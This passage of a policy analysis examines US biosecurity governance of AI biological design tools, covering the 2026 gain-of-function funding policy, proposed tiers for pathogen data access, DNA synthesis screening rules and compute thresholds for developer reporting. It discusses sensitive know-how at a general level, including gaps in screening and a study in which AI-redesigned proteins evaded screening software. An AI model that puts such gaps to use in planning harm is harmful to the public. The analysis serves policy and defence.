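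Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the policy is inconsistent about who needs a committee. One passage refers to institutions whose funded research could be dangerous, and another refers to every institution that receives federal life-science funding.

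The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. It could also face a claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, according to the legal analysis *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, on Mondaq.

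Earlier US rules relied more on lists of pathogens. In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology argues that lists work poorly for new or badly understood risks and are especially likely to fall behind the science. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review because no list could cover everything that life scientists might try.

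But a broad definition gives more power to whoever applies it. In July 2025, NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments when it first tried to carry out Trump's order. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected, because the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the new policy will weaken preparation for outbreaks. With five years of funding at stake, a cautious university may drop a useful borderline project without asking for a review.

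### Whether the policy reaches AI models

The policy mostly doesn't cover AI models. It exempts "purely computational" research, even if the researchers use software to design novel biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. A proposal needs review once it includes plans to make a designed agent that would meet one of the definitions. A university could therefore use federal money to train a model that predicts which changes would make a virus more dangerous, and publish the weights, without a review under this policy.

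Under the exception for entities of concern, the government will not fund a modelling project run in a country of concern. But the policy does not clearly stop an American laboratory from posting a finished model where scientists in that country can download it.

A few provisions could still affect some models. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, which an agency could interpret to include model weights, although the policy doesn't mention them. The plan for a potentially dangerous project can include cybersecurity and limits on sharing technology, so it could cover a model trained as part of that project. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. The 2024 policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, at least had a section of voluntary guidance on computational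 models.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and the administration wants more AI in science. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) mentions the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up research and includes biotechnology among its priorities. However, the exemption works only if the person who makes the design is also subject to review, and once a grantee publishes a model, people who will never apply for a federal grant can use it.

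An agency could narrow this gap by adding a short condition to its grants for model development. Grantees would need an outside specialist to review the project before they trained a model on sensitive data, and again before they released it. Voluntary guidance would recommend the same checks, but under the grant condition, grantees who skipped them would lose funding. The White House might object, since it has the final say on how agencies implement the July policy.

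### Research without federal money

Funding conditions do not bind developers who take no public money. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Batalis (2024) found that US oversight of biological research relied mainly on federal funding, which left the government with little power over other research and little knowledge of it. Of the main mechanisms she listed, only the Federal Select Agent Program applied regardless of funding. That programme controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and does not cover AI models.

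The July policy narrows the gap at universities. An institution that receives federal life-science money has to check all its life-science research and report each year any privately funded work that meets either definition. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for it. The US government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require further legislation.

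Funding conditions probably leave a wider gap for AI models than for work with live viruses. A high-containment laboratory is expensive to build and run, and its owner may need public money. A company or private donor could easily pay to train a small model such as RoseTTAFold, so a developer who dislikes a condition on a small modelling grant can turn down the grant. The rule from November 2026 that grantees buy DNA only from certified suppliers has the same weakness.

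### The proposal to restrict new pathogen data

Controls on data could reach some of the developers that funding conditions miss. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, the February 2026 paper in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues propose limiting public access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" (quoted in Newsmax) and keeping the rest open. They model this on the treatment of health records, which scientists can study under supervision but cannot post online.

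The argument for controlling data is that the computing power and code needed to build a model are widely available, but measuring what viruses do takes money and expertise. The National Academies found that nobody yet has the data needed to design a working human virus from scratch. Governments can therefore still set rules for much of this data before it exists.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to the companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, they endorsed only data controls in general. They did so at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Officials should not cite them as supporters of the five levels below, which come from the companion paper.

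| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern; most biological data belong here | Open to anyone |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect people, animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with records of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to jump between species | Only people with a verified identity |
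| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening beforehand, inside a secure computing environment |

The evidence for Level 1 comes from the experiments with data exclusion in Evo 2 and ESM3. Levels 2 to 4 rest more on the assumption that measurements of a virus's traits would be especially useful to a model. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this because cells and bodies are so complex that they doubt a model could learn those traits from the virus's genome alone. The evidence is therefore strongest at Level 1, where many of the data are already public, and weakest at the levels where controls could do the most good.

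An independent Pathogen Data Board, created by Congress, would turn the levels into precise rules and revise them regularly. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting any, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply no matter who funded the work. Bloomfield and colleagues also want a neutral body to enforce them, because a funder may not be objective about the risks of research it supports. If Congress is slow, they would let NIH start with rules for its own grantees.

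Precise rules will be hard to write. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, which invites inconsistent answers. Their own definitions of Levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase, though they expect the Board to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. No one should enforce the levels until the Board has done so.

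### Objections to restricting data

Much of the relevant data is already public, and nobody can withdraw it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore apply their rules only to new data. People can still retrain today's protein models on public viral sequences, as Maiwald and colleagues did for less than $80. But controls on new data could keep future models from gaining abilities that depend on measurements nobody has made yet. The value of these controls depends on how much the new data would add to what is already public, which researchers have barely begun to measure.

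Laboratories abroad could also publish similar data. The comparison with health records is weakest here, because a hospital's records describe particular patients, whereas another laboratory can repeat a virus measurement. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to cooperate as they did on the Human Genome Project, although the framework would require governments to withhold some data, not share it as that project did. The United States could at least extend the rules to foreign laboratories that it funds, since the July policy already requires them to meet American oversight standards.

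Cost is a more immediate problem for poorer institutions. In a secure computing environment, approved scientists run their code where the data is stored, and only checked results can leave. OpenSAFELY does this for health records in England, but training a large AI model this way would need much more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories can use, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. They also say in the *Science* paper that biosecurity rules should not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries. The fees could exclude these researchers unless the government exempts them.

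Delay can burden researchers as much as cost does. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this experience to argue for deadlines and appeals. Both would help, provided the committees have enough staff to meet the deadlines.

The objection about outbreaks is harder to answer. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who admires the proposal, applies it to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal might have put studies of how the virus enters cells and evades antibodies at Level 3 or 4.

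Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak. But in January 2020, an expert panel would have had to grant the exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. It might be better to keep data on a newly discovered human virus open until the panel decides to restrict them. This would be faster, but some sensitive data would become permanently public.

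Finally, nobody knows for certain which data matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses and acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will fare. If models can learn to predict dangerous traits that way, controls on measurements will be less effective than Bloomfield and colleagues hope. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, adds that records that seem low-risk on their own may reveal a pathogen's characteristics when combined. A board that classified each dataset separately could miss this risk.

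Pannu replied in an interview with Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so governments should try to prevent the worst outcomes even if they are unsure when these might happen. This is a good argument for temporary controls on the small amount of data at Levels 3 and 4. It is less convincing for controls on Level 1 data, because they would cover far more data and inconvenience many more scientists. Governments could resolve some of the uncertainty by funding comparisons like Maiwald and colleagues' for each type of data.

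### A laboratory that wants to train a model on new virus measurements

Suppose a federally funded university laboratory wants to help vaccine designers prepare for new variants of a respiratory virus that infects people. It plans to measure how antibodies respond to changes in one viral protein, train a model on the results and publish the weights. The table compares what the July policy requires with what the data proposal would require if Congress adopted it.

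| Stage | July 2026 funding policy | Proposed data rules |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the measurements | The lead scientist states whether the work could be dangerous gain-of-function research; if it might, the university committee and the government-wide body review it | The lead scientist classifies the data in advance, probably at Level 3, and a committee checks the choice by a deadline |
| Sharing the measurements | No specific limit, unless the project has a risk plan that includes one | Approved users work with the data in a secure environment and cannot download them |
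| Training the model | No special review, unless an entity of concern takes part | Training takes place inside the secure environment |
| Releasing the model | No special review, though the university must avoid releasing information that compromises national security | The raw weights probably have to stay inside |
| Making a virus that the model designed | Review if the work is potentially dangerous; no federal money if it meets the prohibited definition | Any new measurements need their own classification |

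If the laboratory uses only a fragment of the virus that cannot cause disease, the experiment probably falls outside both definitions and needs only the scientist's written statement, not the full federal review. The laboratory could then publish everything, and federal guidance might encourage it to, since the National Academies describe guidance that favours open repositories for federally funded data, with allowances for sensitive material. Before restricting such data, a funder should state which rule takes priority, so that the laboratory doesn't break one condition by following another.

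The data rules would change the project much more. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of raw weights for models trained on highly hazardous data, so the laboratory would have to give up open release. It might still offer the model to vaccine designers through a hosted service, but some of them could no longer adapt it freely. If the government paid for the hosting and answered access requests within a few weeks, the project would probably keep most of its medical value.

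NIH could try these rules with a few volunteer laboratories before Congress creates a board. The trial should record how often different committees assign the same data to the same level, how long approvals take, and how many vaccine researchers give up before getting access.

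## Screening DNA orders and strengthening defences instead of regulating the tools

Funding conditions and data rules are meant to influence what AI models learn. A government can instead act when somebody tries to turn a design into physical DNA, or prepare to limit the harm if that fails. The main such measure is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA check each order and the customer placing it. Governments should make screening mandatory whatever they decide about the tools, because it also guards against people who use no AI. It probably can't replace every control on the tools, though. The American rules of November 2026 bind only buyers with federal research money, and dangerous orders become harder to recognise as design tools improve.

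### Why act where a design becomes physical

Anyone who wants to use an AI-generated design has to obtain the DNA. Researchers usually order it from a company, though some now print it in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA makers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make something biological and being able to do it.

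Halstead recommends making screening mandatory. A screening law avoids two of the problems he found with governing the tools, that developers are scattered and releases can't be reversed, because a DNA maker can decline any order it receives. It can do this whichever tool produced the design, even if the user first retrained the model to undo a safeguard. Screening therefore covers designs from the eight Red tools that are already open source.

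Screening also does not restrict design work done on a computer. If a biologist designs a thousand proteins and orders DNA for ten of them, only those ten are checked.

The argument depends on an attacker needing to buy DNA. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*). A state weapons programme could also make its own DNA. Screening is therefore most useful against individuals and small groups who depend on commercial suppliers.

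### How screening works

A supplier first uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a "sequence of concern", staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack describes this procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* from the point of view of a company that follows it. Many such companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol.

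Some suppliers also report suspicious orders to the authorities, which gives the police a chance to investigate customers who could otherwise try again after being refused. Good records let investigators return to an order that looked innocent at the time.

The hardest technical question is how to define a sequence of concern. Most systems flag an order if it closely matches DNA from a listed organism. This is fairly easy to automate, but it can miss a harmful sequence from an unlisted organism. It can also raise false alarms, because dangerous and harmless microbes share many ordinary genes. Checking what a sequence does instead could catch a toxin whose sequence looks unfamiliar, but only if someone knows or can predict its function, and for many genes nobody can.

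AI design makes screening by resemblance less reliable, because a tool can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to keep its function. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers used AI to redesign proteins and ran the results through the screening software that suppliers use. Some of the redesigned sequences went undetected, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, and the software's developers released fixes before the study was published.

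The study did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the later NIST experiments suggest that many would have stopped working. The finding still matters for policy because a fix is only known to work against the design tools used to test it. Software that passed in 2025 may fail against a better tool in 2027. The Hindustan Times article rightly adds that somebody has to pay for the updates and check that suppliers install them.

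### The American standard that was due to change in October 2026

Companies in the United States began to develop screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and government. For most of that time, the government only gave advice. ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, summarises the current guidance in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The guidance recommends that suppliers and customers verify anyone who receives a sequence of concern and record the transfer, and that makers of benchtop machines build in similar checks.

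In April 2024, the White House science office went further with a framework that required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the screening rules. Suppliers confirmed their own compliance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025), a compliance guide, told buyers they could check a supplier's website for its statement.

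The 2024 framework initially defined a sequence of concern as one whose best match belonged to a pathogen or toxin that the government regulated, except for sequences also found in unregulated organisms, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. From 13 October 2026, the definition was to expand to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Rutgers University told its researchers that this would include sequences with no connection to a regulated agent.

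The requirement to buy from these suppliers began on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. ChinaTalk reports that the administration "nixed" the framework, but the official notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, announced only that agencies would revise or replace it. Ram (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360 on 2 October, still expected the change to function-based screening on 13 October. He added that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to apply the new standard.

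Even if Ram was right, the wider definition lasted only 23 days before the White House replaced the framework. Suppliers had to prepare for a harder test without instructions, and then for a different system. Officials elsewhere who want function-based screening should publish guidance and a set of test sequences for approved screeners well before the deadline.

### What the November 2026 policy changed

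On 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which takes full effect in October 2027. Like the framework it replaces, it works through federal life-science grants. The main difference is that suppliers no longer attest to their own compliance. The table draws on the Johns Hopkins guides and two accounts of the policy, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

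| Question | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirms that a supplier screens properly? | The supplier itself | NIST verifies the screening service, and the health department publishes a list of "Adherent Suppliers" |
| What is a sequence of concern? | One that best matches a regulated pathogen or toxin; from 13 October 2026, also others known to contribute to disease or toxicity | One that NIST's list and algorithm identify |
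| What about benchtop synthesisers? | Rules on their sale | Rules on their sale, and the machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Who reports suspicious orders? | Suppliers | Screeners report flagged orders directly to bodies such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A grantee who breaks the rules faces the same loss of funding as under the July policy on high-risk research, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NTI expects NIST to test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks.

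The policy therefore leaves NIST to choose between screening for resemblance and screening for function. This is better than fixing a definition in the policy, because NIST can revise a list and an algorithm as design tools change. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University, who considers the move to verified screening real progress, told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. CSIS had already warned that budget cuts threatened NIST's expertise. If NIST falls behind, suppliers could hold a government certificate for software that no longer recognises sequences designed with the latest tools.

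According to CITI Program, the new policy will replace the relevant parts of the health department's 2023 guidance only once the policy is fully in force. Until then, the 2023 guidance, which is voluntary, is the fullest federal advice for a supplier whose customers have no grants.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague, and he expects it to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. Gronvall noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require them to. To close this gap, a government could pay for the trade-ins or buybacks, which would probably cost little compared with the rest of the system.

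### Buyers without federal money

A university laboratory with a federal grant must order a DNA sequence from a supplier on the approved list, but a start-up with only private investors can order the same sequence from anyone. If the start-up's supplier also serves universities, it may well screen the order, since running two systems is inconvenient. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

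The policy's drafters wanted it to encourage screening of all orders but included no means of enforcing this. Funding conditions on model developers have the same limit, but it matters more for DNA orders because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen, so Sentinel Bio also wants it to be hard for an attacker to identify them. A public list of approved suppliers makes that harder to achieve. This conflict would largely disappear if every supplier had to screen.

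Bills in Congress would require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced one of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), on 29 January 2026 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and require a review of gaps in existing federal powers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill covers every supplier selling to US customers and provides for audits and adversarial tests.

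A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. NTI's preferred law would also cover resellers and sales to foreign customers, give Commerce a year to write binding rules, and have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

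California may act sooner through Assembly Bill 1864, which would impose similar requirements within the state. Gammack credits California for this but prefers a national law, because a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### What the 2026 open letter asks for

Supporters of these bills often cite a June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, and press accounts of it differ. ChinaTalk describes a call for companies to screen DNA and RNA orders. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* adds that the signatories want manufacturers to keep records so that investigators can trace orders. The letter also calls on legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic nucleic acids "and the equipment needed to make them". A law covering only DNA orders would leave out part of what the signatories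 requested.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter, as did the protein designer David Baker. The AI companies' support is weak evidence that screening is the best policy, because somebody else would have to do it. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped to organise the letter, also lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the signatories. Their support is more persuasive because their companies would have to do the screening, though they would also gain from a rule that bound their cheaper competitors.

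### Britain, Europe and China

Britain has so far relied on voluntary screening guidance from 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also describes parallel initiatives in the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply.

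This would work better for large exporters than for suppliers that sell mostly at home. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% and argues that a US-only system would reduce the risk without eliminating it, since customers could order from more permissive countries. It recommends adding screening to the US–China talks on AI. This is a promising subject because neither government would have to give up an AI capability or open its laboratories to the other. However, the 34% figure counts suppliers rather than sales, and negotiators would need to know which companies ship long sequences abroad.

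India has a commercial reason to take part in screening. The Hindustan Times article proposes that Indian companies sell affordable screening services to laboratories in India and across the Global South, where small suppliers might struggle to maintain their own.

### Whether a legal duty is worth the cost

The older case against regulation is that rules take a long time to write and soon go out of date. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued on these grounds for voluntary guidelines, reinforced by government policies. In the roughly two decades since, the voluntary approach has produced a shared protocol and working software, but it has not got every company to take part. Gammack attributes this to competition, because screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer. The worry about outdated rules is still reasonable, but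 a law can deal with much of it by requiring suppliers to pass regularly updated tests instead of naming a particular method.

Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an estimate for the UK of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. They expect broadly similar results in the United States. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depends on very uncertain estimates of how often people would attempt an attack and how many deaths screening would prevent. The costs are easier to measure. Even if the benefits were only a third as large, screening would still roughly pay for itself.

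Screening rules could burden small suppliers disproportionately. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the main risks for American policy, and large companies would benefit if compliance drove out small ones. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards prevent capture. That may be true if small suppliers can meet the standards cheaply. A government could help by funding free screening software and an office that handles difficult customer checks for companies without biosecurity staff.

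Screening also burdens legitimate customers. A vaccine laboratory orders the kind of sequence that screening should flag, and a delay of several weeks during an outbreak could do real harm. Regulators can reduce delays by letting known laboratories verify their identity and purpose in advance, and by setting a time limit for decisions. Sentinel Bio includes cheap, easy access for legitimate customers in its definition of success, so a system that stops every dangerous order by delaying all the others would not meet that definition.

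### Limiting the harm afterwards

Gronvall sees screening as necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Defences are also the only measures discussed here that still work after somebody has made a pathogen, whichever tool or supplier they used.

Britain has put new money into this approach through the AI Biosecurity Lab. Two-thirds of the lab's possible £300 million depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models can help people operate biological tools. Company funding is acceptable for vaccine research, but the lab should not also judge how dangerous its funders' models are, which is already the job of Britain's AI Security Institute.

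Defences might work less well against a new contagious virus than they did against the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. Some 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and cleaning postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times article. Doctors could respond quickly because the drugs already existed and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A new virus might spread between people and have no existing treatment. Scientists shared the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but Britain and the United States did not begin vaccinating the public until December. Even if a laboratory halved that delay, the virus could still spread for several months.

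Earlier detection would make better use of those months. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a digest of recent articles, mentions Radical Numerics, a company that claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Independent testers should check that claim before a health agency relies on it. The same digest cites the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, which finds that methods for tracing an attack to its source have improved since 2001 but are still not good enough. Tracing matters most against states, because the prospect of being identified might deter a government that can avoid screening by making its own DNA.

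Restricting design tools too broadly could also weaken defences, because vaccine designers use some of them. A rule that slowed their work by a year could cause more deaths in a natural pandemic than it prevented by hindering an attacker, particularly if the attacker could download an older model.

### Whether screening and defences can replace controls on tools

Governments can screen DNA orders and strengthen defences instead of regulating most biological tools. A model that designs industrial enzymes adds little danger, and if somebody misused it, a DNA supplier would have a chance to notice. Governments can also take this approach with tools that are already public, because controls on access to them come too late.

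The case for screening DNA orders instead of regulating tools is weaker for an unreleased tool that could substantially improve a pathogen. ChinaTalk points out that a screening system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail disastrously if one competent attacker finds the gap. This is a reason both to screen everywhere and not to rely on screening alone. If the developer also keeps the tool from people without a legitimate use for it, an attacker has to overcome two barriers that fail for different reasons.

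The barriers are not completely independent, because a powerful design tool can weaken screening. Screening companies need to test their software against new tools, and to do that in time they must learn about the tools before the public does. In the case of the Microsoft study, they were able to release fixes before the paper appeared. A developer who posts a new protein-design model online has no obligation to wait for such fixes. A government could issue guidance asking developers of the most capable tools to give NIST or a verified screener access to the model a few weeks before release, and could make this a legal duty if developers declined.

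## Placing legal duties on developers

Developers generally break no law by posting a powerful biological design tool online without warning the companies that screen DNA orders. A government could let developers decide whether to release their tools but require them to report what they are building, have it evaluated, use safeguards and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. These duties would also apply to developers who ignore guidance and take no public money.

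Drafters must first decide which tools to cover. In 2023 the United States used computing power as the criterion, which is easy to measure but turned out to be a poor guide to danger. A definition based on what a tool can do would be more accurate, but officials could apply it only after someone had tested the tool.

### The American compute threshold

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). The second threshold is lower presumably because biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots.

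Few tools reached the lower threshold. AlphaFold 2 was trained with about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, roughly 33 times below it. Halstead wrote in the main text of his 2024 post that the duty might apply to only one existing model, but his appendix names three: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, xTrimoPGLM-100B used six times the threshold amount of compute. But its developers are in China, where the United States would have struggled to enforce a reporting duty. Galactica is a language model that Meta trained mostly on scientific text, so it probably did not meet the "primarily" condition. On a strict reading, ESM3 may have been the only one of the three whose developer had to report.

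Nobody appears to have published a current count of models above the threshold, but Evo 2 is one of them. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which gives 6 × (4 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, some 22 times the threshold. Other models have probably crossed it since 2024, though perhaps not many, because Villalobos and Atanasov found that the compute used for biological models rose steeply from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards.

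A compute threshold has advantages for a regulator. Developers can calculate before training whether they will cross it, officials can check the calculation without knowing any biology, and most university groups are exempt without filling in a form.

But a compute threshold selects the wrong tools. EVEscape, the predictor of viral immune escape that the *Global Risk Index* marks for immediate attention, falls far below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use roughly ten times as much compute as specialised protein models such as AlphaFold. A threshold therefore tends to catch broad models first, even when a specialised one would be more useful for a particular dangerous task. And if biological models are limited more by data than by compute, as experts cited by Aharony suspect, a larger training run will not reliably produce a more capable tool.

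The wording of the 2023 order left two further gaps. Retraining an existing model on virus data may take very little compute, so the adapted model falls outside the rule unless the drafters also count the compute used to train the original. The word "primarily" created the other gap, because neither threshold would have covered a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 60% text and 40% biological sequences.

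### What developers had to report

Covered developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or interference. They also had to submit the results of relevant red-team tests and describe any steps taken to make the model safer. The order did not require them to hold back a model that did badly in these tests. As Halstead points out, no American regulation required developers of biological tools to assess the risks.

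The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Developers of the largest models would have had to notify the department every quarter of any training they planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The proposal left biological models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to "a separate survey". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal never became a final rule. There is therefore little public evidence of what officials would have learned about biological tools or done with the information.

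The Commerce Department based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports and inspect records to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Another administration could use the same power without waiting for Congress. But the power is for collecting information, so a government that wanted to require evaluations or safeguards would probably need a new statute.

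Developers' reports would be most useful for tools that outsiders cannot examine. NTI's spring 2026 survey describes a growing number of companies that offer biological design through web interfaces or APIs, and warns that limited access may make it harder to see what the models can do. If such a company publishes little, an assessment based on published literature will miss its model. With a confidential report, officials would at least know that the model exists. For an open tool with a detailed paper, a report would mostly repeat what officials could already read, unless it arrived before release.

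### Defining a tool by its data, capability or purpose

A rule could define the tools it covers by the data their developers used, their capabilities, or their stated purpose instead of by compute. The table applies each of these definitions, and the 2023 threshold, to four invented tools. "Yes" means a rule using that definition would cover the tool.

| Invented tool | Level of concern | Compute above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | New, sensitive virus data | Dangerous capability shown in a test | Stated purpose is work on human pathogens |
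|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large model of crop genomes | Low | Yes | No | No | No |
| A small model, trained on public virus sequences, that predicts how a virus could escape immunity | High | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A small protein designer, trained on public structures, that could help someone improve a toxin | High | No | No | Yes | No |
| A small model, trained on new measurements of a human virus, that predicts how well a vaccine keeps in storage | Low | No | Yes | No | Yes |

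A definition based on training data is nearly as easy to apply as a compute threshold, because developers know what they trained on. It is also consistent with the results of the data-exclusion experiments. But it covers harmless tools that use sensitive data. Limiting it to new data would miss tools that gain a dangerous ability from sequences already in public databases, while including public data would cover much of ordinary virology.

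A tool's intended purpose is the weakest basis for deciding which tools a rule covers. No developer will declare that a tool is for making weapons, so the drafters would have to name a legitimate field, such as research on human pathogens. The rule would then mainly affect people who design vaccines or track new variants, and would miss general protein design tools that could be misused just as easily.

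Only the capability definition classifies all four tools correctly, partly because the table assumes that the test has already been done and has worked. A developer would not know whether the rule applied until after an evaluation. Specialists also don't agree on where to draw the line. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists the lack of standard capability thresholds as a current gap. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an article by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that computer security experts had a clearer idea of which AI capabilities would be dangerous than biology experts have now. A vague definition would also cover too much. "Can predict the effects of viral mutations" describes EVEscape, but also software that helps to choose next year's flu vaccine.

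A sensible rule would therefore use different definitions for different duties. Developers could send a short notice if they use listed types of sensitive data, claim a listed capability, or exceed a compute threshold. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed similar triggers for closer scrutiny. Officials would then use capability to decide which of the notified tools need an evaluation or a safeguard. The notice triggers would still miss the toxin example, because its developer used public data and never mentioned toxins. To cover such tools, the regulator would need the power to name an individual tool after an assessment such as the Index, with reasons and a right of appeal.

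### Compulsory evaluation before release

Bloomfield and colleagues made the most developed proposal for compulsory evaluation in a 2024 article in *Science*. They want a US federal agency to have the authority to require independent safety and security evaluations of a narrow class of advanced biological models before release. The duty would apply to all models in that class, including those funded by private companies.

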